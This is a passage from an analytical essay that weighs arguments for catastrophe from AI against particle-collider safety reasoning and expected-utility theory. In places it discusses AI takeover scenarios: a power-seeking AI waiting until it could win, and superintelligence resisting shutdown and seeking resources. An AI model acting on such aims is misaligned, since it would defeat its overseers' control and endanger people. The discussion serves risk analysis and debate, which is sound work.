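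Even so, the argument from Bob works only if he is patient and judges his chances well. Real plotters often move too early, and failed coups are common. An AI that wanted power but overestimated its strength would fail in public, giving developers a survivable accident to study. There would be no such accidents only if every dangerous system held back until it could win, or if capability jumped from harmless to unbeatable in one step. Either is possible, but the steam comparison gives no reason to expect it.

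The forum essay's author also argues that people cannot understand how something that outthinks them will think, and so doubts that methods which work on weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. This argument is not enough to justify the doubt, because a chess player who cannot predict a stronger opponent's moves can still be sure that the opponent is trying to win. The author grants that developers would probably be all right if alignment were easy and their methods did carry over, but still gives an offhand estimate of about a 10 percent chance of extinction in that case.

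Soares himself suggests a way to make the decisive attempt easier. Newtonian mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, so he advises anyone who must rely on a new theory of AI to use it for the smallest task that would be enough. This sensible advice weakens the claim that the theory must work perfectly on the first try, since it would only have to work a little beyond the range where people had tested it. They would still need some idea of where that range ended. Carnot's figures for a one-degree fall were all within about 20 percent of the truth, but his figure for a thousand-degree fall was impossible, and he only suspected that something was wrong.

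## Particle colliders and safety arguments that do not need the full theory

Carnot could not test his figure for a thousand-degree fall in temperature. Physicists who build particle colliders deliberately take on a similar problem, because a new collider is meant to go beyond what anyone has tested. When people worried that two of these machines might destroy the Earth, physicists answered partly with theory and partly by pointing out that similar collisions had already happened in nature in enormous numbers.

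The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, was designed to smash gold nuclei together. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, mainly collides protons, at higher energies. Before RHIC started, Brookhaven's director asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek to review the possible disasters. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they finished in September 1999 and found no reason to delay RHIC.

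### The feared disasters

The fear specific to RHIC concerned strange matter. Protons and neutrons are made of two light kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain many of the heavier strange quarks, and a small lump of it is called a strangelet. The revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps would have to last long enough to matter, a collision would have to produce one, and the stable form of strange matter would have to be negatively charged. A negatively charged lump would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat this until it had absorbed the planet.

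Another fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy space, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

People also feared that colliders would make black holes. Under ordinary gravity, RHIC fell short of making one by a factor of about $10^{22}$. But in some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes strong at very short distances. If so, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Wilczek had given a theoretical reason why colliders of the time could not make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined that reason.

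Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, is validated, but physicists cannot solve its equations reliably for strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues could call stable strange matter unlikely, but they could not rule it out. Nine years later, a CERN panel wrote that a first-principles theory of strange matter was still out of reach (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*). Jaffe and colleagues also did not think theory alone gave a compelling bound on vacuum decay. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody has detected this radiation.

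### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast protons and nuclei from space. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so all their energy is available to make new particles. A cosmic ray hits something at rest, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. When a proton of energy $E$ hits a proton of mass $m$ at rest, only about $\sqrt{2Emc^2}$ is available. To match the LHC's 14 trillion electronvolts, a cosmic-ray proton needs about $10^{17}$ electronvolts, and some cosmic rays have a thousand times that.

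Ellis and colleagues estimate that about $5\times10^{-14}$ cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC's collisions hit each square centimeter of the Earth per second. Over the Earth's whole surface and its 4.5 billion years, this comes to more than $3\times10^{22}$ collisions. The LHC's two largest detectors each expected about $10^{17}$, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programs, and the Sun about a billion.

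Suppose nature has made $N$ collisions, each with probability $p$ of causing a disaster. The chance that all of them were harmless is

$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-Np},$$

which is tiny unless $p$ is around $1/N$ or smaller. A machine that makes $n$ collisions of the same kind therefore carries a total risk of roughly $n/N$ at most. For vacuum decay, Jaffe and colleagues put $N$ at about $10^{47}$ collisions between iron nuclei, counting the whole region of space and time from which a bubble could have reached us. RHIC would make about $2\times10^{11}$ collisions in ten years, so the bound is $2\times10^{-36}$. Counting only nuclei about as heavy as gold, which are much rarer, raises it to $2\times10^{-26}$.

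Physicists can do this calculation without knowing how the vacuum decays, but it is valid only if the natural collisions are as dangerous as the artificial ones.

### Collision products that move differently

Strangelets are where this requirement causes trouble. Jaffe and colleagues looked at the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. But a strangelet made there would usually be moving fast, and collisions with lunar soil might tear it apart before it could stop and grow. One made in a collider might be almost at rest. Allowing for one lunar strangelet in a million to survive, they got very different bounds on RHIC's lifetime risk, depending on which collisions they counted:

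| Collisions counted | Number on the Moon so far | Bound on RHIC's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at an older accelerator's energies | $10^{28}$ | $2\times10^{-11}$ |
| Gold on iron, at an older accelerator's energies | $10^{23}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energies | $2\times10^{22}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energies | $2\times10^{17}$ | 1 |

A bound of 1 rules nothing out. The other three rows would be useless too if collisions made strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding nuclei's center of mass, because every strangelet produced on the Moon would then be moving too fast to survive.

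Arnon Dar and two colleagues avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space, where some products would be slow. New stars would sweep up any strangelets, which would convert the stars and make them explode. From the observed rate of supernovae, they derived a limit of about $2\times10^{-8}$ over RHIC's lifetime. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* quotes "beyond reasonable doubt" from the safety claims used to justify starting the experiments. The supernova limit also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second could come to rest at RHIC and begin to grow, but one made in space could decay long before a star formed. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several such gaps, some of them new, though none affected the theoretical case for safety.

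Jaffe and colleagues conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", so they relied on theory where the evidence fell short. In earlier experiments, each proton or neutron added to a clump of particles had cut the yield to about 0.02 of its previous value, and they assumed a factor of 0.2 for each added strange quark. A dangerous strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would need 22 strange quarks. Building it up from a nucleus of two particles gives $0.02^{18}\times0.2^{22}$, or about one strangelet in $10^{46}$ collisions. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a partial model, but RHIC would still be safe if the estimate were wrong by a factor of $10^{20}$.

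### Black holes and dead stars

Black holes raised the same problem of speed. Most would start with an electric charge, which would slow them down until they stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. The survival of both is therefore good evidence that charged black holes are not dangerous. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth or the Sun, but one made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth to capture.

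Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, looked at white dwarfs, dead stars that pack the mass of the Sun into the size of the Earth and could stop even neutral black holes. They did not know the distance at which gravity would change from its extra-dimensional form to the ordinary one, and this distance determines how fast a black hole grows. So they bounded the growth rate by assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible in a star. If the distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a meter), growth inside the Earth would take longer than the solar system will last. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. Every distance falls in at least one of these ranges, so the argument works without knowing the actual distance.

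The argument still depends on facts about stars. Strong magnetic fields deflect cosmic rays, so the argument can use only heavy white dwarfs with weak fields. Giddings and Mangano name eight, and measurements of the oldest one's mass differ. They also used neutron stars, which are denser but have stronger fields. For these, they relied on companion stars, where cosmic rays can hit and produce neutral black holes that the neutron star's field would not deflect. That bound would weaken if the most energetic cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei. Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case at each uncertain point, much as LA-602 did, and they had more independent checks.

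### When the safety argument is wrong

The LHC calculations came with great confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number cannot be the probability of disaster. It is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound. Then

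$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid\neg A).$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

$$P(X)=0.999\times10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx1.001\times10^{-6}.$$

The true estimate is about a thousand times the reported one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the reported figure to $10^{-40}$ would barely change the true estimate.

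A one-in-a-thousand chance that a safety argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, though the rate may be lower in physics. Dar's argument has about 30 steps, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error in each would give the whole argument about a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error.

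The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it using a model of when planets form, and calculated a risk below $10^{-12}$ per year. For black holes, the survival of distant white dwarfs is evidence that largely avoids the flaw, because people could have lived to notice if those stars had been destroyed.

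The second one-in-a-thousand in the example, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is harder to defend. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure. Their judgment seems too severe, since most flaws in a proof of safety don't make the thing dangerous, and the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found did not overturn the conclusion. But Ord and colleagues were right to ask for an argument about this number. They also recommend making several independent arguments for the same conclusion. Three arguments that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing would all fail one time in a billion if they were independent, but arguments that rely on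 the same quantum theory are not fully independent.

### Applying the formula to arguments for danger

Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument raise a very low estimate and lower a very high one. Let $A$ be the claim that the conceptual argument for AI catastrophe is sound, and suppose that a sound argument would make extinction 95 percent likely. If the argument is flawed, the reader falls back on $P(X\mid\neg A)$, the estimate they would have made without it, so a flaw does not show that AI is safe. Similarly, people who thought boilers burst because low water turned into explosive hydrogen were wrong about the cause, but the boilers still burst.

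The table shows the resulting probability of extinction for several values of that fallback estimate, or prior.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Prior of 1 in 30 million | Prior of 2% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 30.1% |

Someone who finds the argument fairly convincing gets a high estimate whatever the prior. If they doubt the argument, most of their estimate comes from the prior, unless the prior is very small. The fallback estimate had a weight of one in a thousand in the collider example, but here it has a weight of at least a half.

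The two smaller priors are real survey results from the same group. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked 912 college graduates for the percentage probability of extinction through AI by 2100. The median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for odds of "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The respondents were not experts, and they had presumably heard some arguments about AI, so the figures aren't pure priors. But they support Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such numbers are feelings.

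People also cannot choose the other inputs freely, because $P(X)$ is never less than $P(X\mid A)\,P(A)$. A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.38 percent and accepts 95 percent for $P(X\mid A)$ must think the argument has at most a 0.4 percent chance of being sound. That is a strong claim about an argument whose steps many informed people find plausible, and the forecaster ought to be able to say which step fails.

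Anyone who estimates the soundness of the AI argument by multiplying the probabilities of its six lines has to ask how likely each line is if the earlier ones are true. As a warning, titotal cites a 2015 forecast in which Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican primaries, which comes to about 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so he has a better chance of surviving the later ones.

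### Is there a natural record for AI?

A true counterpart to the cosmic-ray evidence would be observations of what happened when many earlier civilizations built superintelligence. Nobody has found such evidence, so people argue instead from human evolution, human institutions and existing AI models.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to support premise 2, that training does not produce the goals its designers want. Natural selection favored whatever left more descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. Critics reply that selection is far cruder than training, because developers can choose the examples, adjust the network directly and test the result. A defender can answer that developers still reward behavior without knowing what produces it. Either way, evolution supplies one case of a species intelligent enough to ask the question, and only such a species could ask it.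 One case can show that an outcome is possible, as a single strangelet would have, but gives very little evidence of how often it occurs.

Institutions offer many more cases. Humanity has lived with thousands of companies and governments that can do things no individual can, and they often pursue aims that none of their members chose. Optimists can count this as evidence that people can control agents more capable than themselves, while pessimists can point to wars and coups. But institutions consist of people, who need food, work at human speed and sometimes refuse orders, and an AI might have none of these limits. Institutions may then be poor evidence about AI, just as the Earth's survival is poor evidence about the danger of black holes that pass straight through it.

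Existing models are the most similar to future AI, and people have used them billions of times without a global catastrophe. But existing models are weaker than the systems people fear, whereas many cosmic rays have more energy than the collider produces. titotal gives an example of how little can be learned about a huge event from a record of small ones. Researchers fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending that curve to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years, but the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven. titotal advises against taking the result very seriously, and thinks a similar curve for deaths caused by AI would be even less informative, because it would describe only present technology.

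In the first row of the lunar table, physicists used weaker collisions as evidence about stronger ones. They could do this because strangelets are cold and fragile, so hotter collisions should make fewer of them, and experiments at several energies fitted this. Ellis and colleagues planned to check it again with the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions. Using existing models in the same way would require evidence that AI becomes less likely to escape control as it becomes more capable. Premises 3 and 4 of the argument for danger imply the opposite, so the safety record of weak models can't settle the dispute without a separate argument about whether risk rises or falls with capability.

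## Expected-utility theory as a stand-in for physics

Defenders of the argument for danger have no natural record like the one physicists had from cosmic rays, so they rely more on theory. Their main candidate is expected-utility theory, the core of idealized agent theory. If it constrains every capable agent, whatever its design, it could support premise 3, that a superintelligence will seek resources and continued operation, much as nuclear theory supported Bethe's conclusion that a bomb would not ignite the air.

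### The theorem and its four conditions

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard version in the 1940s, in their book on the theory of games. They imagined an agent choosing between gambles with known probabilities and set four conditions on its preferences:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
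- **Transitivity.** An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. This rules out outcomes that are infinitely good or bad.
- **Independence.** An agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.

They proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when some function $u$ gives each outcome $x_i$ a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

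$$EU=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$.

The theorem also provides a way to find the utilities. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. An outcome in between has a utility of p if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and the worst outcome otherwise. If the worst outcome is $0 and the best is $5 million, an agent that is indifferent between a certain $1 million and an 80 percent chance of the $5 million has a utility of 0.8 for the $1 million.

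The theorem does not specify what the agent wants or whether it calculates anything. It also gives no reason to think a real agent meets the four conditions. Coherence arguments are meant to supply that reason.

### Money pumps

Yudkowsky presented such an argument in a 2016 talk at Stanford, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Suppose a traveler prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If each ride costs $10 and the traveler starts in Berkeley with $300, they will be back in Berkeley with $270 after three rides and want to leave again. They will run out of money after ten laps.

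Yudkowsky's other example concerns independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. With the utility of getting nothing set at 0, the first preference requires

$$u(\$1\text{m})>0.9\,u(\$5\text{m}),$$

and the second requires $0.45\,u(\$5\text{m})>0.5\,u(\$1\text{m})$. Doubling both sides of the second gives $0.9\,u(\$5\text{m})>u(\$1\text{m})$, which contradicts the first.

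To exploit this, let the person play only if a coin lands heads, and let a switch set which prize they play for. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the flip, the person compares a 50 percent chance of $1 million with a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands heads, they compare a certain million with a 90 percent chance of $5 million, and they pay another penny to move it back. They lose two cents on heads and one on tails, so they would have done better to leave the switch alone.

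This trick works only on people who consider each trade on its own. Anyone who foresaw wanting to switch back would not pay the first penny. Philosophers have designed money pumps that work on some agents who plan ahead, but these require extra assumptions about how the agents plan.

The talk's third example does not involve a swindler. A hospital has $1.2 million and must choose between a $1 million liver transplant for one child and other spending, such as $500,000 to maintain a scanner and $400,000 for an anesthetic monitor. Suppose the scanner would save three lives and the monitor two (invented figures). The transplant would then save one life, while the scanner and monitor would save five for $900,000. If an administrator cannot save more lives by reallocating money, the spending must be roughly consistent with a single price per life, even if the administrator finds that idea offensive.

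This is the most persuasive of the three arguments, because waste is a more common problem than swindlers. It does assume, however, that the hospital's goal is to save lives. Given that goal, coherence determines how to spend the money, but we could not have inferred the goal from coherence alone.

Yudkowsky concludes from examples like these that sufficiently advanced agents will behave as if they had consistent utility functions, because their designers or their own improvement will have removed the obviously wasteful behavior.

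### Ideal cannonballs

Defenders acknowledge that real AI systems are not ideal agents, but reply that physicists also began with objects that do not exist. MIRI makes this case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue set in a world with airplanes but without calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso thinks that a pilot could reach the Moon by pointing the craft at it and steering. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, says that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in space. She is trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth answers that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

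Beth's cannonball stands for a problem MIRI was working on, that of how an AI that rewrites its own code could be confident that the new version would keep its goals. If the new version is smarter, the old one cannot check in advance everything the new one will do. It has to trust the new version's reasoning in general, but a system of formal logic cannot prove that an equally powerful system is sound, because of a limit related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

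Much of the dialogue's force comes from readers knowing that Beth is right to study cannonballs. In our world, physicists can check the idealization. A cannonball would stay in orbit just above the ground at a speed of $\sqrt{gR}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $R$ the Earth's radius, or about 7.9 kilometers per second. Newton had a better test in the Moon, which is about 60 Earth radii away. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate toward the Earth at $9.8/3600$, or 0.0027 meters per second squared. Its distance and its orbital period of 27.3 days imply the same figure.

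The Moon's motion supported the theory behind the ideal cannonball calculation, but nobody has found a comparable observation for the theory of ideal agents. The cannonball calculation also leaves out air, whose effects engineers can measure and add back. The theory of ideal agents leaves out limits on computing power and the effects of training, and nobody knows whether including them would correct the theory slightly or replace most of it. A reader who reviewed the dialogue added that a rocket engineer can set the speed and direction that go into the equations of motion, but a developer can't use a theory of ideal reasoning to work out which part of the training to change.

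Beth also claims that a plan has roughly no chance of working unless someone can explain rigorously why it should work in principle. That is plausible for hitting the Moon, but Newcomen's engine pumped water for decades without such an explanation. Beth could answer that the Moon is a very small target, whereas an engine can work badly and still be useful. Applying that answer to AI assumes that good AI behavior is also a small target, which is premise 2, so the dialogue can illustrate that premise but not support it.

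### Chess with unlimited computing power

MIRI's main historical example is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, an automaton that appeared to play chess, must have a person inside. Each step of a calculation fixes the next, he reasoned, but a chess player can answer a move in many ways, so no machine could play. There was a person inside, but Poe's reasoning was wrong. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly. It would follow every possible line of play to the end, mark each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work backward, assuming that each side always chooses its best move.

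Shannon estimated that there were about $10^{120}$ possible chess games, so no real machine could search them all. A practical program looks some moves ahead and approximately scores the positions it reaches. Deep Blue, a much faster program of this general kind, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. MIRI concludes that if people know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they "merely" need faster algorithms. If they would not know what program to write even then, they do not yet understand the problem, and by this standard nobody understands how to build a friendly AI.

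In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used the chess example to justify MIRI's research program. They wanted to lay foundations for general intelligence as Shannon had for chess. Their topics included how an agent should model a world that contains the agent, how it should treat mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how people could make it accept correction. Because they thought testing plus intuition would not be enough when mistakes could be catastrophic, they wanted an ideal algorithm as a standard for judging practical shortcuts, though they did not expect anyone to run it. As an example of what tests can miss, they cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to produce an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby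 computers. This could not have happened in a simulation that included only the parts the experimenters thought relevant.

Chess is a favorable case because its rules define winning exactly, so Shannon could describe the perfect player without working out what the player should want. We can also learn little from his analysis about how any particular program will play, just as we can learn little about a particular steam engine from Carnot's ideal engine.

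Language models, too, show that builders can succeed without the unlimited-computing solution. Nobody has written down an ideal algorithm for composing a good essay, yet the models compose them. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that poorly understood methods might be enough to create superintelligence, but that people would probably be unable to align the result. The first part of that forecast looks much more plausible now than it did in 2014, and the second is still disputed.

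Poe's essay is awkward for anyone who reasons about machines from general principles. MIRI calls it stunningly sophisticated for its time and says Poe identified the number of possible moves as what makes chess hard for a machine. He was also right about the Turk, but his general argument was completely wrong, and opening the cabinet would not have revealed the error.

### Apollo and the demand for predictions

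In a series of text conversations on Discord in 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed how far to trust expected-utility theory. Soares moderated, and MIRI published the transcripts.

In the second conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected-utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space program was much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they also went to the Moon. He argued that the human brain is large, but whatever makes its behavior coherent is simple, and simple patterns carry over to new situations.

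Apollo is good evidence that an intelligence shaped for one environment can pursue distant aims in a very different one, which makes it more plausible that training an AI on ordinary tasks could produce a general planner. It is weaker evidence for expected utility. The engineers who worked on Apollo presumably had the same inconsistent preferences about gambles as everyone else, and Yudkowsky had said in his Stanford talk that people are "wildly inconsistent" and do not really have utility functions. So Apollo also shows that agents can get to the Moon without satisfying the theorem's conditions. Yudkowsky could reply that the engineers succeeded because of the consistent part of their behavior. That may be true, but showing it would require a way to measure consistency.

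Ngo instead wanted predictions that expected-utility theory had produced before anyone knew the answer. People often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and he thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. Evolutionary theory had produced many of them, and expected-utility theory should have too if it was just as deep. He found it strange that a theory could yield strong claims about superintelligence but no predictions that people could check.

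Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions are true but too familiar to impress anyone. It predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. The world could have been full of creatures that wanted to roll down hills instead, he said, but a skeptic dismisses the prediction as common sense. He added that there are only two major examples of general optimizers to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Ngo thought the theory's failure to predict anything new about these examples was more serious because there were so few of them.

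Ngo has the stronger argument, mainly because the familiar predictions also follow from cruder accounts than expected utility. A person who follows habits and rules of thumb will also look for a way around a regulation. But Yudkowsky did make one more specific prediction, that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and roughly multiply the two sets of weights when dividing limited resources between plans. This was very hard to test in 2021, but researchers have since begun to measure the preferences of language models, which offers a way to test it.

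A commenter on the exchange proposed another test using bacteria. Many bacteria can use energy to turn substance A into substance B, and also to turn B into A. A cell that ran both reactions at once would waste energy in a cycle, like the traveler between Berkeley and San Jose. If the theory is right, one can assign each substance a value at any moment such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose inputs have a higher value than its products. The commenter made this prediction without having seen any experiments on it. If a cell did run a wasteful cycle, the commenter would expect it to have some use that biologists had overlooked, and would treat the cycle as strong evidence against the theory if it had no use.

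This is the sort of answer Ngo was asking for, but if researchers can always propose another hidden benefit, no cycle will ever count against the theory. Some animals do run such cycles and use the heat. Physicists who saw an engine beat Carnot's limit would likewise look for a hidden source of energy, and their confidence is justified because they have found one every time an engine seemed to do so. Even a perfect result in bacteria would show what natural selection does to metabolism over a very long time, which is somewhat different from what training does to a neural network.

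When Ngo asked for nearer-term forecasts, Yudkowsky gave guesses that depended little on expected-utility theory. He said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that held impressively humanlike conversations, and companion chatbots have since become popular. He also said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized, though he softened "expect" in a later comment. Paid driverless taxis now operate in several American cities. Neither outcome is much evidence for or against the theory, and Yudkowsky stressed how hard such things are to predict.

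### Abstractions that turn out to be about something else

Ngo also worried that even powerful abstractions become messy when applied to the real world. His example was Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that an AI could become vastly more capable by improving its own design. Before self-improvement became the main route to greater capability, developers made great progress by training neural networks with far more computing power.

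Yudkowsky answered that his argument had not been false but was about a later stage, and something else had happened first. He compared it to a company that prepares to serve a million users but fails earlier because it cannot hire enough programmers. He also thought it unhelpful to call the world messy without saying in which direction the mess will push. Ngo replied that it pushes predictably away from the abstraction. He added that anyone who forecasts this way assumes, without saying so, that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. If that assumption is false, the forecast is wrong even if the argument is correct about its own subject. Yudkowsky replied "Sure" and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

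This concession was important because the Castle Bravo designers relied on a similar premise that turned out to be false. For AI, the premise covers much more, including how future systems will work and how people will train them.

Yudkowsky also didn't claim that his theory was as well established as physics. If this were thermodynamics, he told Ngo, he would just say that nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine, and the debate would be over. He compared his position to being lost in a forest, where he would guess which way was north and start walking, but would be wrong to walk as confidently as someone with a map. That is a sensible attitude to a partial model, but it is harder to reconcile with the title of the book he and Soares published four years later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

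### Momentum or fitness

Ngo had already named the view that reasoning and intelligence have a simple and powerful theory "realism about rationality". He compared momentum, which physicists can define with a short equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Biologists need the concept of fitness but cannot treat it the same way, because an organism's fitness depends on practically everything about its body, genes and surroundings. Someone who thinks intelligence is like momentum will expect to learn about real agents by studying ideal ones. Ngo leaned toward thinking it is more like fitness, since intelligence looks messy in people, animals and neural networks. He later described the disagreement more precisely as one about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the particular systems that worry us.

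The comparison is less damaging to theory than it first seems. Biologists have derived precise predictions about fitness in special cases. In 1967 William Hamilton considered insects whose offspring mate with one another where they hatch. If $n$ mothers lay eggs in the same place, he calculated, the best share of sons is

$$\frac{n-1}{2n}.$$

The formula gives a proportion of sons of one quarter for two mothers and close to half for many. For a single mother it gives zero, which is taken to mean just enough sons to fertilize her daughters. Experiments on parasitic wasps later found roughly this pattern. Hamilton succeeded by choosing a case where fitness depended on something researchers could count. If intelligence is like fitness, agent theorists might do best to look for similar cases, and the bacteria are a reasonable candidate.

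People on MIRI's side answer that their case does not need intelligence to be like momentum. Beth says that parts of a real rocket will never have a compact mathematical description, but she still wants mathematics so that people can state ideas clearly enough to find the mistakes in them. Soares and Fallenstein say that a theory too idealized to implement can still help people design and evaluate practical methods. If intelligence is too messy for any theory, that should make aligning a superintelligence harder.

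These are good reasons to do the research, and the last is a version of the warning claim, but none of them supports a confident forecast. Inferring from ideal agents that a real superintelligence will resist being switched off requires real systems to be close to the ideal in that respect, whether or not intelligence has a short equation. So MIRI can drop the momentum view and keep its research program, but premise 3 then needs other support.

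### Any behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more technical objection in his 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Any system maximizes expected utility under some utility function. For a robot that only twitches, that function can assign 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for a rock, so knowing only that a system maximizes expected utility is not enough to predict what it will do next.

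The trick can also make the traveler's choices consistent. Perhaps they value being in San Francisco having just come from Berkeley. In that case they got what they paid for, and their preferences are not circular. A money pump shows that someone is irrational only if observers already know which outcomes the person cares about.

One can reasonably reply that people worry about systems with fairly simple goals concerning the state of the world, such as making money or curing a disease, and not about systems with such contrived utility functions. Developers have commercial reasons to build systems with simple goals, as Shah accepts. But the argument now depends on a claim about what developers will build and what training will produce, and the evidence for that claim has to come from AI systems and the companies that make them. Theorems about power face the same difficulty, since their conclusions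 depend on which goals one considers likely.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked a different step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). People in the field often cite theorems as proof that an agent will be open to sure losses unless it maximizes expected utility. Thornley reviewed these theorems and concluded that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes the four conditions and does not show that an agent that breaks them will lose anything.

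He argued this most strongly about completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still has none when the law salary rises by $1,000. This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent agent would take the law job for any extra pay. The agent prefers the better-paid law job (L+) to the ordinary one (L) but cannot rank either against music (M). A trader might offer it M in place of L+, and later L in place of M. If the agent accepts both trades, it ends up with L when it could have kept L+.

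Thornley answers that the agent can refuse any option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. It can still trade L+ for M, but it then refuses L because it gave up L+ earlier. The agent thus never suffers a sure loss, even without ranking law against music.

The rule works, so an agent can avoid sure losses without having complete preferences. It may still face pressure to complete them. An agent with a gap in its preferences can be modelled as a committee of two that acts only when both members agree. Tomorrow the committee will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One would give the first member 10 units of benefit and take 1 unit from the second, and the other would do the reverse. If each member keeps a veto, the committee refuses either offer and gains nothing. If the members agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $0.5\times10-0.5\times1$,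 or 4.5 units. This agreement makes the committee behave more like an agent that adds up benefits on a single scale. But the result requires members who can weigh gains and losses by their probability, foresee the offers and keep a bargain. A gap in a trained system's preferences may not resemble such a committee.

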